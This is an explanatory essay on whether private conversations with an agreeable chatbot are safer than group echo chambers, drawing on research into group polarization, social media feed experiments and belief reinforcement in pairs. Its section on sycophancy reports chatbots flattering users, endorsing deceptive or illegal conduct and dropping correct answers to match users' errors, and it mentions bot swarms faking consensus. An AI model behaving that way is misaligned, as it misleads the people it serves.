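# Is a one-person echo chamber with a chatbot safer than a social one?

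## The argument and its terms

In ordinary speech, an echo chamber is a place where people mostly hear their own opinions repeated back to them. Writers usually apply the phrase to groups, such as an online forum or the audience of a partisan radio show. Chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that converse in text, have made possible a version with only one human, who regularly talks to a program that mostly agrees. Some people think this private version does little harm because it involves no crowd. A more cautious view is that it does some harm but is still safer than the social kind.

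Suppose that Ruth and Daniel both believe, wrongly, that a new phone mast is causing headaches in their town. Ruth spends her evenings in an online group of several hundred people who share the belief. Daniel spends his with a chatbot, which tells him his suspicions are reasonable and helps him work out the details. Neither hears much from anyone who disagrees. Daniel may seem better off, because the chatbot has no reputation to defend, doesn't compete with him to be the most alarmed, and won't offer to drive out to the mast with him. Whether he is better off depends on what exactly is bad about Ruth's group.

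### Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles

C. Thi Nguyen's philosophy paper *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes two things that are often both called echo chambers. In an epistemic bubble ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief), opposing voices are missing. This can happen without anyone planning it. People fill their Facebook pages with friends, and friends tend to think alike, so the network is a poor source of news. In an echo chamber, members may hear opposing voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines it more fully as a community that trusts insiders far more than outsiders, maintains this gap in trust by discrediting outsiders and talking up insiders, and admits only people who share the beliefs that support the gap.

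Ruth's group is a bubble if its members have never come across the engineers' measurements of the mast, and an echo chamber if they have seen the measurements but decided that the phone company bribed the engineers.

The difference matters most when somebody tries to help. A person in a bubble has no prior reason to dismiss the evidence they are missing, so showing it to them may be enough. In an echo chamber, the same evidence can make things worse. In Nguyen's toy example, a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts control everyone outside the group, and that these outsiders will call the followers lunatics. When outsiders do, the prediction comes true and the leader looks more reliable.

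Nguyen treats both bubbles and echo chambers as social. The communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, on whose work Nguyen builds, likewise define an echo chamber as a kind of enclosed group. Daniel cannot be in one on those definitions, but they don't settle whether the chatbot is misleading him. Nguyen's *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020) does allow for a smaller, "personal" echo chamber, which a well-meaning individual can build alone in subjects where no empirical test shows who the real experts are. Ethics and art may be such subjects, but phone masts are not. Daniel's case stays open if an echo chamber is defined as a setting in which a person hears mostly agreement and learns to distrust those who disagree, however many people it contains. His evenings with the chatbot plainly have the agreement, but if he still believes his doctor when she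 contradicts it, he is only in a bubble.

### Sycophancy, mirroring and where they come from

A feed is the stream of other people's posts that a social media platform selects and ranks for a user. A chatbot instead writes new text in reply to one person, and that text depends heavily on what the person has just typed.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence warrants, so a chatbot that agrees with a true statement is not being sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or something illegal. On questions of fact rather than conduct, *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites a test using mathematical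 and medical questions, in which models gave up a correct answer to fit a user's mistaken one about 15% of the time. Another test found that models tended to give way within a handful of turns in longer exchanges.

Mirroring, a narrower term, means returning a user's own view to them, restated or elaborated, as if it were a second opinion. Daniel types that the headaches began in March, when the mast went up, and the chatbot replies that the timing is striking and deserves investigation. The reply adds nothing to what Daniel said, yet it reads as though someone else had looked at the case and reached the same conclusion. Nguyen illustrates this kind of error with Wittgenstein's image of a man who looks through identical copies of a newspaper and grows surer of the headline with each one.

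MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people each made about 90 queries to a chatbot over two weeks. The researchers compared how five models behaved with and without that history, and found that a long history could lead a model to start mirroring its user's views. One of the researchers, Shomik Jain, warned in MIT News that people who outsource their thinking to a chatbot over a long period may end up in "an echo chamber that you can't escape."

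Much of the tendency seems to come from training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer has it write several answers to the same question and asks people to rate them. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Au Yeung and colleagues note that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate. Suppose two answers are otherwise equally good and raters pick the agreeable one 55 times in 100. The reward model learns to score agreement a little higher. Training for the highest score then pushes the chatbot toward the agreeable answer nearly every time, unless something else in the training holds it back. Ratings from ordinary users can have the same effect. Axios' *AI sycophancy* recounts how OpenAI withdrew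 an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 after users complained of extravagant praise. The company partly blamed a new training signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Developers now work to reduce sycophancy, but Au Yeung and colleagues, writing in August 2026, say that recent models from the leading companies still show it.

### The argument in four premises

No writer appears to have set out the whole case for the private echo chamber in print, so the following version is a reconstruction.

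1. The harm of an echo chamber comes from what a group adds.
2. Agreement from a single partner does little to belief.
3. A chatbot conversation contains nobody but the user, who stays in ordinary contact with other people.
4. Any resulting error stays with that person.

A long line of research supports the idea that a group adds something. Most of it concerns group polarization, the shift of a like-minded group to a more extreme view after discussion. Other parts of the argument appear in recent commentary, sometimes in support of the opposite conclusion. In the Harvard Gazette's *If you're boring, it's good to know that you're being boring* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says, "There is no one there on the other side of the screen." This is almost word for word the first half of premise 3, but Véliz means it as a warning. With nobody there to egg Daniel on, there is also nobody to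 care whether he is wrong.

Others see the lack of an audience as a benefit. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) points out that chatbot conversations are generally private and chatbots do not compete with people for prestige, so a user can concede a point without losing face. An essay from the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard, contrasts "intimate conversations without social consequences" with two decades of public performance online. The philosopher Dan Williams calls language models "a kind of anti-social media" in an essay that Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media* summarises.

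These optimists are mostly defending a different claim, however, so their views shouldn't count as support for the argument about Daniel. They think a chatbot is safer because it *doesn't* go along with the user. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in an essay republished by Asia Times, argues that someone who talks politics with a chatbot hears something closer to the country's average opinion than to that of their own circle. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, expects chatbots to bring people's pictures of reality closer together, whereas social media drove them apart, but his main reservation is sycophancy. The argument about Daniel is bolder because it accepts that the chatbot agrees with him, the very risk that concerns Matthews, and holds that this agreement matters little without a crowd.

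The argument has direct opponents. Au Yeung and colleagues propose that influence between a user and a feed runs largely one way, while a chatbot and its user influence each other, because the user steers the replies turn by turn and those replies shape the user's beliefs. If so, the private setting has a danger that the feed lacks, but the proposed mechanism would need its own evidence. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reject even the optimists' version, which they call "a seductive argument."

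"Harmless" and "safer" draw on the four premises differently.

| Premise | What "harmless" needs | What "safer" needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harm comes from what a group adds | The group accounts for nearly all of it | The group adds some harm |
| 2. A single partner's agreement does little | True as stated | Nothing: one partner may do a lot, if a group does more |
| 3. Nobody else is in the conversation, and ordinary contact continues | Both halves true | The chatbot brings no dangers of its own as large as the group's |
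| 4. The error stays with one person | True, and the error is also trivial for that person | The error spreads less than a group's would, or does less damage overall |

"Harmless" is much the easier of the two claims to refute. If one agreeable partner can noticeably shift what Daniel believes, then he has been harmed, even if Ruth has been harmed more. Premise 4 cannot make the claim true. If Daniel's headaches come from high blood pressure, but he blames the mast and never sees a doctor, his error may shorten his life even though it has reached nobody else.

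"Safer" could still be true despite all of that, but it could be wrong for another reason. Daniel avoided whatever the crowd contributed to Ruth's evenings, but he also got a partner that is available at three in the morning, will discuss masts indefinitely and answers only him. Those features could matter more than the ones he escaped. "Harmless" and "safer" also need different evidence. An experiment that compares people who use an agreeable chatbot with people who use none can provide evidence against "harmless." Testing "safer" requires comparing chatbots with groups, preferably on the same beliefs and by the same measure.

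### What "safer" could mean

Even then, "safer" covers at least four quantities, and the same setting may not be safer on all of them. The first is how often a setting distorts beliefs, such as how many of a thousand people in Daniel's position end up more wrong than they began. The second is how badly it distorts them, which might range from a few points of misplaced confidence to a delusion. The third is how many people are affected in all, including those who never took part but adopted the belief from someone who did, or were harmed by what that person did about it. The fourth is how easily the error can be corrected.

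The first and third come apart most sharply. Imagine a forum with 100,000 members that leaves one in ten of them badly misinformed, and a chatbot with a billion users that does the same to one in a thousand. Joining the forum is a hundred times riskier than using the chatbot. The forum misinforms 10,000 people and the chatbot a million. A parent deciding what to allow at home would care about the risk to each user, and a health ministry might care more about the total. (The figures are invented, and they leave out anyone the forum's members go on to persuade.)

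How easily an error can be corrected depends on Nguyen's distinction between bubbles and echo chambers. If the chatbot merely leaves out the other side, Daniel is in a bubble, and the ordinary contact assumed in premise 3 should be enough to correct him. For example, his sister might mention that her headaches began a year before the mast went up. But if months of conversation have convinced him that his sister is naive and his doctor compromised, he is in an echo chamber, and hearing this from her will not help. Premise 3 therefore requires that Daniel still sees other people and still believes them.

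### A diary, a flattering friend and a feed full of bots

If Daniel had written his suspicions in a private diary, it would contain only his views and never object, but hardly anyone would call it an echo chamber. The reason seems to be that Daniel knows he wrote it, so he wouldn't mistake rereading an entry for getting a second opinion. A mirroring chatbot may be less harmless than a diary because people hope for something different from it. Cheng (2025), an earlier version of the study on affirmation, observes that people who ask for advice often want an outside opinion or an unbiased perspective, and that unwarranted affirmation can give them an unearned sense of endorsement. Unlike a diary, a chatbot can also find arguments that Daniel had not thought of.

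A flattering friend is a real second person, so premise 3 does not apply, but one friend is not a group. If such a friend could draw Daniel deeper into his mistake by agreeing with him every evening, that would count against premise 2 and any strict reading of premise 1. Jordi Weinstock, a speaker at the event behind Harvard Law School's *Your chatbot may be the friend that isn't*, said that billionaires lose touch with reality because nobody says no to them, and that chatbots now treat everybody like a billionaire. The comparison does not quite fit, because a billionaire has many flatterers, which is closer to Ruth's situation than to Daniel's. Unlike a chatbot, a friend also goes home, gets bored, and hears other opinions, so evidence about pairs of people may understate a chatbot's effect. It could also overstate the effect if people care less about a program's approval than about a friend's.

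The bot-filled feed is the hardest of the three to classify because it involves only one human, like Daniel's evenings, but looks to that person like Ruth's group. *LLM Echo Chamber* (2024) describes a small working version, a chatroom where one human meets several bots. The bots start chatting among themselves when the user arrives, argue that vaccines are harmful, and adapt to information they gather about the user. Vox raises the prospect of "bot swarms" that would do something similar on real platforms, creating the appearance of a consensus that does not exist.

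"No crowd" can therefore mean that no other people are present, or that the user has no impression of other people agreeing. Premise 3 uses the first meaning. If the damage in Ruth's group comes from the impression of many independent voices, software can create that impression, and the absence of other humans doesn't protect the user. If the damage comes from having real friends to impress and allies to act with, the person in the bot-filled room lacks those too, and premises 1 and 3 still fit together.

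## What a group adds to a belief

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He asked people how much risk the characters in invented dilemmas should take. The participants answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas in small groups and agreed on an answer to each. The groups usually recommended more risk than their members had on their own.

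More than 300 studies grew out of this result, and for several years researchers tried to explain why groups were reckless. Then they found dilemmas that made groups more cautious. One concerned a young father with a secure but badly paid job who was thinking of selling his life insurance to buy shares. Most people advised against it, and after talking it over they advised against it more firmly. Discussion seemed to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists now call group polarization. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) writes that people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more after talking to each other. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group decisions, describes similar shifts among jurors and panels of judges.

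*Knowledge through social networks* notes that "polarization" can mean either that a single group moves toward an extreme or that a population's views diverge. Sometimes one leads to the other. When researchers in Colorado assembled small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex unions, groups in liberal Boulder generally moved left and groups in conservative Colorado Springs moved right. Ruth's group, where everyone already blames the phone mast, can polarize only in the first sense.

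According to Premise 1, an echo chamber is harmful because of what a group adds. If so, the cause of this shift should disappear without the group. Psychologists have two main explanations of the shift, and whether its cause would disappear depends on the explanation.

### A lopsided pool of arguments

According to persuasive-arguments theory, people in a discussion respond to the arguments they hear, and a group that leans one way will mostly produce arguments for that side. Suppose Ruth and four other members each know two arguments that the mast causes headaches and one that it doesn't, and no two of them know the same argument. After they share everything, each knows ten arguments for and five against. The ratio is the same, but the lead has grown from one argument to five, so a person who honestly adds them up will feel surer, even though nobody has lied to Ruth or pressured her.

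Real groups are probably worse than this, because the five counterarguments may never come up. Sunstein's *conformity and the dangers of group polarization* (Quillette, 2019) cites a good deal of evidence that groups dwell on information most members share and neglect what only a few hold. If one member has read the engineers' measurements but doesn't mention them, the count is ten to four.

### Standing in the group

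According to social comparison theory, people adjust the opinions they state to influence what others think of them. *Polarized Ukraine 2014*, a paper on modelling political opinion, describes them as working out the group's average opinion and then stating one slightly beyond it. In Ruth's group, members admire vigilance. Suppose six of them privately rate their worry at 7 out of 10 and each assumes the others are at about 6, so each thinks she is more vigilant than most. At the first meeting they discover that the average is 7. Anyone who still wants to be a little ahead must now say 7.5 or 8. When several people do, the average rises, and the same thing can happen again the next week.

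The mistaken guess in this example is realistic. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* reports two experiments from the 1970s in which people made more extreme choices than they predicted others would make.

Testing the theory requires showing people others' positions but not their reasons. In 1978, the psychologist David Myers showed people how others had answered a set of questions, with no discussion. The people who saw these answers gave more extreme ones than people who did not. But seeing others' positions usually has a smaller effect than a real discussion.

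A more famous experiment, by Solomon Asch, shows how often people conform to a group even when nobody offers an argument. As Sunstein describes it, eight people looked at a line on a card and picked the line of equal length from three others. Seven of them worked for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same plainly wrong answer. People normally made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but in those rounds the one real subject was wrong 36.8 percent of the time.

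Asch's result is weaker evidence about Ruth than it may appear. His subjects moved to the group's position but not past it, so they conformed without polarizing. They also had no stake in the answer, whereas group polarization is likely when a subject matters to the people discussing it, according to EBSCO's overview of the research. The experiment also mixes two kinds of influence that Sunstein separates. Some subjects may have treated the others' answers as information, thinking that seven people were unlikely to be wrong. Others may have known the right answer but not wanted to look foolish.

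### Which explanation does more of the work

In most groups the two theories predict the same thing, because a one-sided group gives its members both one-sided arguments and mostly like-minded people to impress. The predictions differ for the groups that Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) put together in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, where about half the members favoured each side of an issue. The two halves should move further apart if people mainly want to stand out among their own allies, but closer together if people mainly respond to arguments, since each half now hears reasons it lacked.

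In two experiments with 455 students, the halves moved much closer together. There was some ordinary group polarization, but it was small by comparison. The halves converged less on popular topics, as one would expect if people had already heard most of the arguments.

This is good evidence that arguments matter, but it doesn't show that social standing is unimportant. The prediction that the halves would separate assumes that people compare themselves with their own side. Someone who wanted the whole room's approval might have moved toward the middle. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that arguments and social comparison both play a part, and that arguments make it easier for people to shift in a direction they already have social reasons to take. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that comparison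 is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization.

In his 1986 review of the experiments, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute, usually in combination, and that the effects of arguments tend to be larger. Textbooks have kept both, and Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* cites Isenberg for the claim that they "have stood the test of time."

### What remains when the crowd leaves

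The explanation with the larger effects doesn't require a crowd. Ruth could become surer by hearing ten arguments against the mast and five in its favour, but all fifteen could come from one person, a book, or a chatbot that Daniel asks every evening for more reasons to suspect the mast.

Group discussion is not enough to polarize people. The political scientist James Fishkin has brought together diverse groups to discuss public issues, and Sunstein notes that these groups do not systematically polarize. Sunstein attributes this to the setting, in which the organisers provide material covering the competing claims. In the experiments that do find polarization, the members bring the arguments themselves.

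Part of the shift may come from people repeating their own views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating a view made people more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members adopted and repeated one another's arguments. This bears directly on mirroring, because Daniel explains his theory to the chatbot most evenings and the chatbot explains it back to him in better prose. But Brauer and colleagues studied people talking to people, and a chatbot's repetition may not have the same effect.

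Sunstein's *Quillette* article adds corroboration as a third explanation of group polarization. People who are unsure of a view tend to state it moderately, and they become more confident and more extreme when others agree with them. This requires someone to agree, but it may not require a crowd.

Comparison does seem to need other people. Daniel is the only person in his conversation, so he can't try to be more vigilant than the others, and he has no reputation with the chatbot to protect. He may still compare himself with people he only hears about. Myers's subjects never met the people whose answers they saw, so there might be a similar effect if a chatbot told Daniel that most of his neighbours were even more worried than he is. But an ordinary agreeable chatbot gives him much less to compare himself with than Ruth gets from several hundred members posting every day.

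The research on group polarization is therefore strong evidence against the claim that nearly all of the harm comes from the group, which is the version of premise 1 required to show that a one-person echo chamber is harmless. The weaker version, required to show only that it is safer, holds up because Ruth has an audience as well as the lopsided arguments.

### What a feed adds to a group

Most of these experiments put a handful of people in a room for a single discussion. Ruth's group meets on a social media platform, whose feed adds at least three things.

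X (formerly Twitter) ranks posts in its algorithmic feed partly by how much people react to them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that users would see in that feed and in a chronological one. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from political activists were about 27 percent more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common.

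The likes are also visible. Members of a discussion group have to guess what the others admire, but on a platform Ruth can see that her measured post about the mast got 4 likes and her neighbour's furious one got 300. If social comparison theory is right, this should speed up the process, since it gives everyone an exact and constantly updated measure of what earns approval. (This is an inference from the theory. The experiments described below did not test like counts separately.)

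A group can also add hostility toward outsiders. *Users’ polarisation in dynamic discussion networks* cites Sunstein's argument that a group is especially likely to polarize when it can set itself against another group. One reason may be that when people think of themselves as members of a group, they start to exaggerate how far it differs from its rivals. Hostility also leads members to distrust anyone who disagrees, which turns an epistemic bubble into an echo chamber.

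Social media feeds can contain many hostile political posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to score political posts on X for eight features, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. About a third of the political posts their participants saw were hostile by this measure, or roughly one in ten of all posts. The participants were Americans whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, and the study took place in an election summer, so the figure for the average user would be lower. On Facebook in 2020, only about 7 percent of what the typical American user saw was political.

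Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that favours engagement would therefore spread hostility indirectly, by showing people more politics.

### Three experiments on real feeds

People with extreme views seek out others who share them, so a survey showing that heavy users of partisan feeds are more extreme is weak evidence that the feeds made them so. Better evidence comes from experiments that change the feeds of randomly chosen users and leave other users' feeds alone.

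The largest of the three took place on Facebook during the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) worked with researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, which could not block publication. For three months they moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of about half of 23,377 consenting users. Like-minded sources fell to 36.2 percent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 percent for the comparison group. These users saw 92 posts from like-minded sources on a typical day, compared with 143 for the comparison group.

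Nyhan and colleagues then looked at eight measures of attitude. They included extremity of political views, belief in false claims and affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party and its supporters. None of the eight changed measurably. The researchers could rule out effects as large as 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. A shift of 0.12 would move somebody from the exact middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.)

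This result is some evidence against the view that hearing mostly from one's own side does the damage, but the experiment was a limited test of that view. Cutting like-minded posts by a third still left participants seeing many of them. Most of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources, and posts from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded material, and they warn that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good.

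Piccardi and colleagues changed the tone of the X feed instead of its political leaning. They used a browser extension that reordered posts as the page loaded, so they didn't need X's cooperation. For a week, some of the 1,256 participants saw far fewer hostile posts, some saw about a quarter more, and the rest kept their normal feeds. Everyone rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people who kept their normal feeds, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

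The warming after a week's browsing was about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, since the national average has moved slowly. The margins of error are wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the people who saw fewer hostile posts. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but that effect had faded by the final survey.

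In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

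Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect. While it was on, people began following conservative activists whom it had shown them. Users who turn it off keep following those accounts and so still see their posts, which Gauthier and colleagues think partly explains the result. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

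The result is evidence that feeds can change minds, but it doesn't demonstrate group polarization. Opinion moved in one political direction, mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Affective polarization did not change for anybody.

### Do feeds polarize people or reveal them?

Some researchers conclude from this record that feeds polarize people. Brady and Finkel, who reject the case for chatbots as a moderating influence, make this claim about social media in their title. Piccardi and colleagues provide direct causal evidence for it. Researchers who hold this view can also explain the Facebook result. If years of using a platform have already shaped whom people follow and what they believe, three months of a milder feed may come too late to have a visible effect. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit this view somewhat better.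 Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarized.

All three feed experiments share a further limitation. Each changed what some individuals saw while everyone around them carried on as usual. If social media has made politicians and journalists more extreme, that has affected people with normal feeds and people with altered ones, so comparing the two groups would miss that effect.

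Others think that feeds mostly display opinions people already had. The philosopher Dan Williams argued something similar in October 2025. Nyhan and colleagues also suggest that a person's feed may reflect who they already are more than it supplies their opinions. In support of this, they found that users who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to click on, like or share the ones that remained, as though making up for the loss. The popular picture of sealed online worlds is also exaggerated, since only about one in five American Facebook users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

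The experiments support a position between these two. Feeds can change political attitudes, as they did in two of the three experiments. But the changes were small, and the experiment that most directly reduced agreement found none. The strongest claims about social media and democracy depend on effects that build up over years or spread through whole societies. Those effects may be real, but no experiment of this kind has measured them.

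### How large the social harm is

For an average user, then, the harm from these social feeds was modest. Over one to seven weeks, they shifted feelings by about two points on a 100-point scale, or political opinion by about an eighth of a standard deviation. A chatbot that moved its users by more than that in a few conversations would already be doing worse than the feeds did, at least on the outcomes the experiments measured.

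An average shift of two points, however, could mean that everybody moved by two, or that one person in twenty moved by forty and the rest stayed put. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether some groups of users reacted more strongly than others, dividing people by characteristics such as ideology, digital literacy and how much like-minded material they saw, and found no reliable difference in any of 272 comparisons. That makes a large hidden effect in those groups less likely. But they were not looking for people like Ruth, who spends every evening with several hundred others who share one false belief. Such a group could affect its members much more than an ordinary feed affects an ordinary user. The laboratory studies of discussion come closer to her situation, but they followed people through only a conversation or two, and Ruth has been going back for months.

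## Belief reinforcement between two people

According to premise 2, agreement from a single partner has little effect on a person's beliefs. Psychologists were studying pairs of people decades before people confided in chatbots, so we can test the premise on humans alone. The test needs a baseline because people can also harden their own opinions without a partner.

### Thinking and repeating alone

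In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser showed that merely thinking about something tends to make a person's opinion of it more extreme. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* (1975), Tesser and Cowan gave 64 students short descriptions of imaginary people and asked how much they liked them. Half the students then spent 90 seconds thinking about the person, while the rest filled in an unrelated questionnaire. When they rated the person again, 52 percent of the thinkers' opinions had moved further in their original direction, compared with 39 percent of the others'.

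The difference came from descriptions with only four adjectives, and thinking had almost no effect when there were eight. Tesser and Cowan suggest that people who know little about something fill in the gaps with details that fit what they already feel. If so, Daniel is at some risk, since he knows very little about phone masts. Researchers have demonstrated the basic effect repeatedly (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011, *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*).

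Repeatedly stating an opinion aloud can also make it more extreme. In *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) asked 61 students to say how they felt about issues such as gun control and nuclear power. Some issues came up once, some three times and some five times, and nobody replied. The students then marked their views on a 29-point scale. On issues they had spoken about five times, their answers averaged 9.1 points from the midpoint, compared with 8.0 on issues they hadn't spoken about.

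The opinions themselves may not have changed. In *Real or Artifact?* (Norris, 2011), people judged colours repeatedly and became more confident. In the second of two experiments, their answers became more extreme when they used a somewhat vague number scale, but not when they answered with shades of colour. Some may have chosen higher numbers to show that they felt surer. This distinction matters little for Daniel, because growing surer of a false belief is already harmful. Even a private diary may do some damage if he writes down the same suspicion every night.

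### What a partner adds to repetition

Brauer and colleagues' experiments, which found that group members grow more extreme by repeating themselves, also give some idea of how much of group polarization this repetition explains. In the first experiment, students in groups of four met in pairs for one-minute exchanges, each speaking for 30 seconds while the other listened. Afterwards, their opinions on issues they had discussed were about one point further from the midpoint of a 29-point scale than their opinions on other issues.

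Each time a student stated a view, it moved outward by about 0.09 points. The students stated their view on each issue 2.6 times on average, so repetition would account for a little under a quarter of the shift. (This is a rough calculation from the published averages. The researchers claim only that repetition explains "at least part" of polarization.)

Hearing the same view again had no reliable effect, but hearing it from an additional person added about 0.21 points. That increase was of borderline statistical significance and gives premise 2 some support. Three people who each blame the mast once may be more persuasive than one friend who blames it three times.

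The partners in that experiment could not respond to each other. In a second experiment, groups of three talked more freely, and the researchers secretly told one member either to reuse the other members' arguments or to avoid doing so. When that member reused arguments, each time a speaker stated a view, it became more extreme by 0.44 points, compared with 0.14 when the member avoided reusing them. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance until the researchers excluded a group whose members kept saying that they knew nothing about the issues. If the result is right, having one person reuse a speaker's arguments can roughly triple how much the speaker's view shifts with each statement. Brauer and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people feel validated when somebody else uses their argument.

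### Questions that produce their own answers

People can also get agreement from a partner who isn't trying to flatter them. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) asked some students to find out whether a stranger was an extravert, and others whether a stranger was an introvert, by choosing 12 questions from a list of 26. Those checking for extraversion favoured questions such as how the stranger would liven up a party. Those checking for introversion tended to ask questions such as what the stranger disliked about loud parties.

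A shy person can answer the first of these questions only by describing something outgoing. When 40 students carried out their interviews, judges listened to recordings of only the answers. They rated the people whose interviewers were checking for extraversion as more extraverted, confident and energetic than the other interviewees, although interviewers had been assigned at random.

Offering $25 for the most revealing set of questions made no difference. Only two of the 30 students competing for the prize planned to ask equal numbers of both kinds of question.

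Suppose Daniel asks a neighbour when her headaches started, and after some thought she says April. Daniel counts this as another case, though almost anyone could have supplied a date. Expectations can shape behaviour as well as answers. *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978) found that people behaved with more hostility when their partners expected them to be hostile.

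The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok replied that people care about how diagnostic a question is, meaning how well its answer separates one possibility from another. If 80 percent of extraverts and 20 percent of introverts would say yes to a question, a yes multiplies the odds that someone is an extravert by four. If the figures are 55 and 50 percent, a yes multiplies the odds by only 1.1. In Trope and Bassok's studies, people preferred the more diagnostic questions in every condition. They also favoured questions about the trait they were checking for, but only when the researchers had described that trait and not its opposite.

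In *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, Swann and Giuliano (1987) found that people asked more questions that looked for what they expected when they were more certain of it. Students chose eight questions for a person who had supposedly taken a personality test. When the researchers described the test as extremely accurate, the students picked an average of 4.7 questions that looked for the expected trait and 3.3 that looked for its opposite. When the researchers described the test as wrong almost as often as right, the students split their questions about evenly.

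In another experiment, Swann and Giuliano found that merely entertaining a belief made evidence in its favour seem more diagnostic. This partly reconciles the two camps, because someone can sincerely look for the most informative question and still ask a leading one. The general tendency has held up well, and Sacchi (2014) cites six later papers for it, including two by Trope and Bassok themselves. But Daniel probably asked fairer questions in his first week of suspicion than he does now.

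### Saying is believing

Speakers also adjust what they say to suit a listener, and can end up believing the adjusted version. In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes gave students an ambiguous description of a man and asked them to describe him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to match the listener's attitude. Later, their memories and impressions of the man had shifted in the same direction.

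Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) recount that the shift did not occur when students expected to describe someone but never did. In their own experiments, they reproduced the effect and found a limit to it. People who slanted a description to suit a member of their own group came to remember the person as they had described them, but people who did so for an outsider did not. The difference depended on how far the speaker trusted the listener's judgement. So a single listener can change what a speaker believes, if the speaker trusts that listener's judgement enough.

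### Pairs that stop listening

Two people who agree may also become less open to everyone else's views. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller asked people to estimate quantities, alone or in pairs, and then to revise their estimates after seeing someone else's. Individuals moved about 32 percent of the way toward the other estimate, and pairs about 20 percent. If the first estimate was 40 and the outside one was 60, an individual would move to about 46 and a pair to about 44.

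The pairs were more confident in their estimates, which explained why they were reluctant to change them. Heath and Gonzalez had already found in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (1995) that people become more overconfident after talking to others. Their best explanation was that having to justify their choices in conversation makes people surer of them.

Critics objected that pairs should give advice less weight than individuals do. If all opinions are equally good, an individual should give one adviser's opinion half the weight, but a pair has already combined two opinions and should give it a third. Minson and Mueller (2013) responded that two people who have talked something over no longer have two independent opinions. Their pairs had been off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, compared with 34.4 when the estimates of two people who hadn't talked were averaged.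 They calculated that pairs would have been most accurate if they had given a single adviser slightly more than half the weight.

Pairs do seem to heed advice less than individuals do, though researchers disagree about whether this is reasonable. *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, by the critics Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), reports three more studies with 303 pairs and 194 individuals, run partly to see whether the result would replicate. Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020) cite those studies and the original as evidence that groups discount advice more heavily than individuals do.

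None of these people believed anything strange, and none had known their partner for months. But the result matters for premise 3, which relies on Daniel's ordinary contacts to correct him. If he and a friend have agreed that the mast is to blame, his sister's account of her headaches may sway him less than if he had reached that view alone.

### Friends, subordinates and shared delusions

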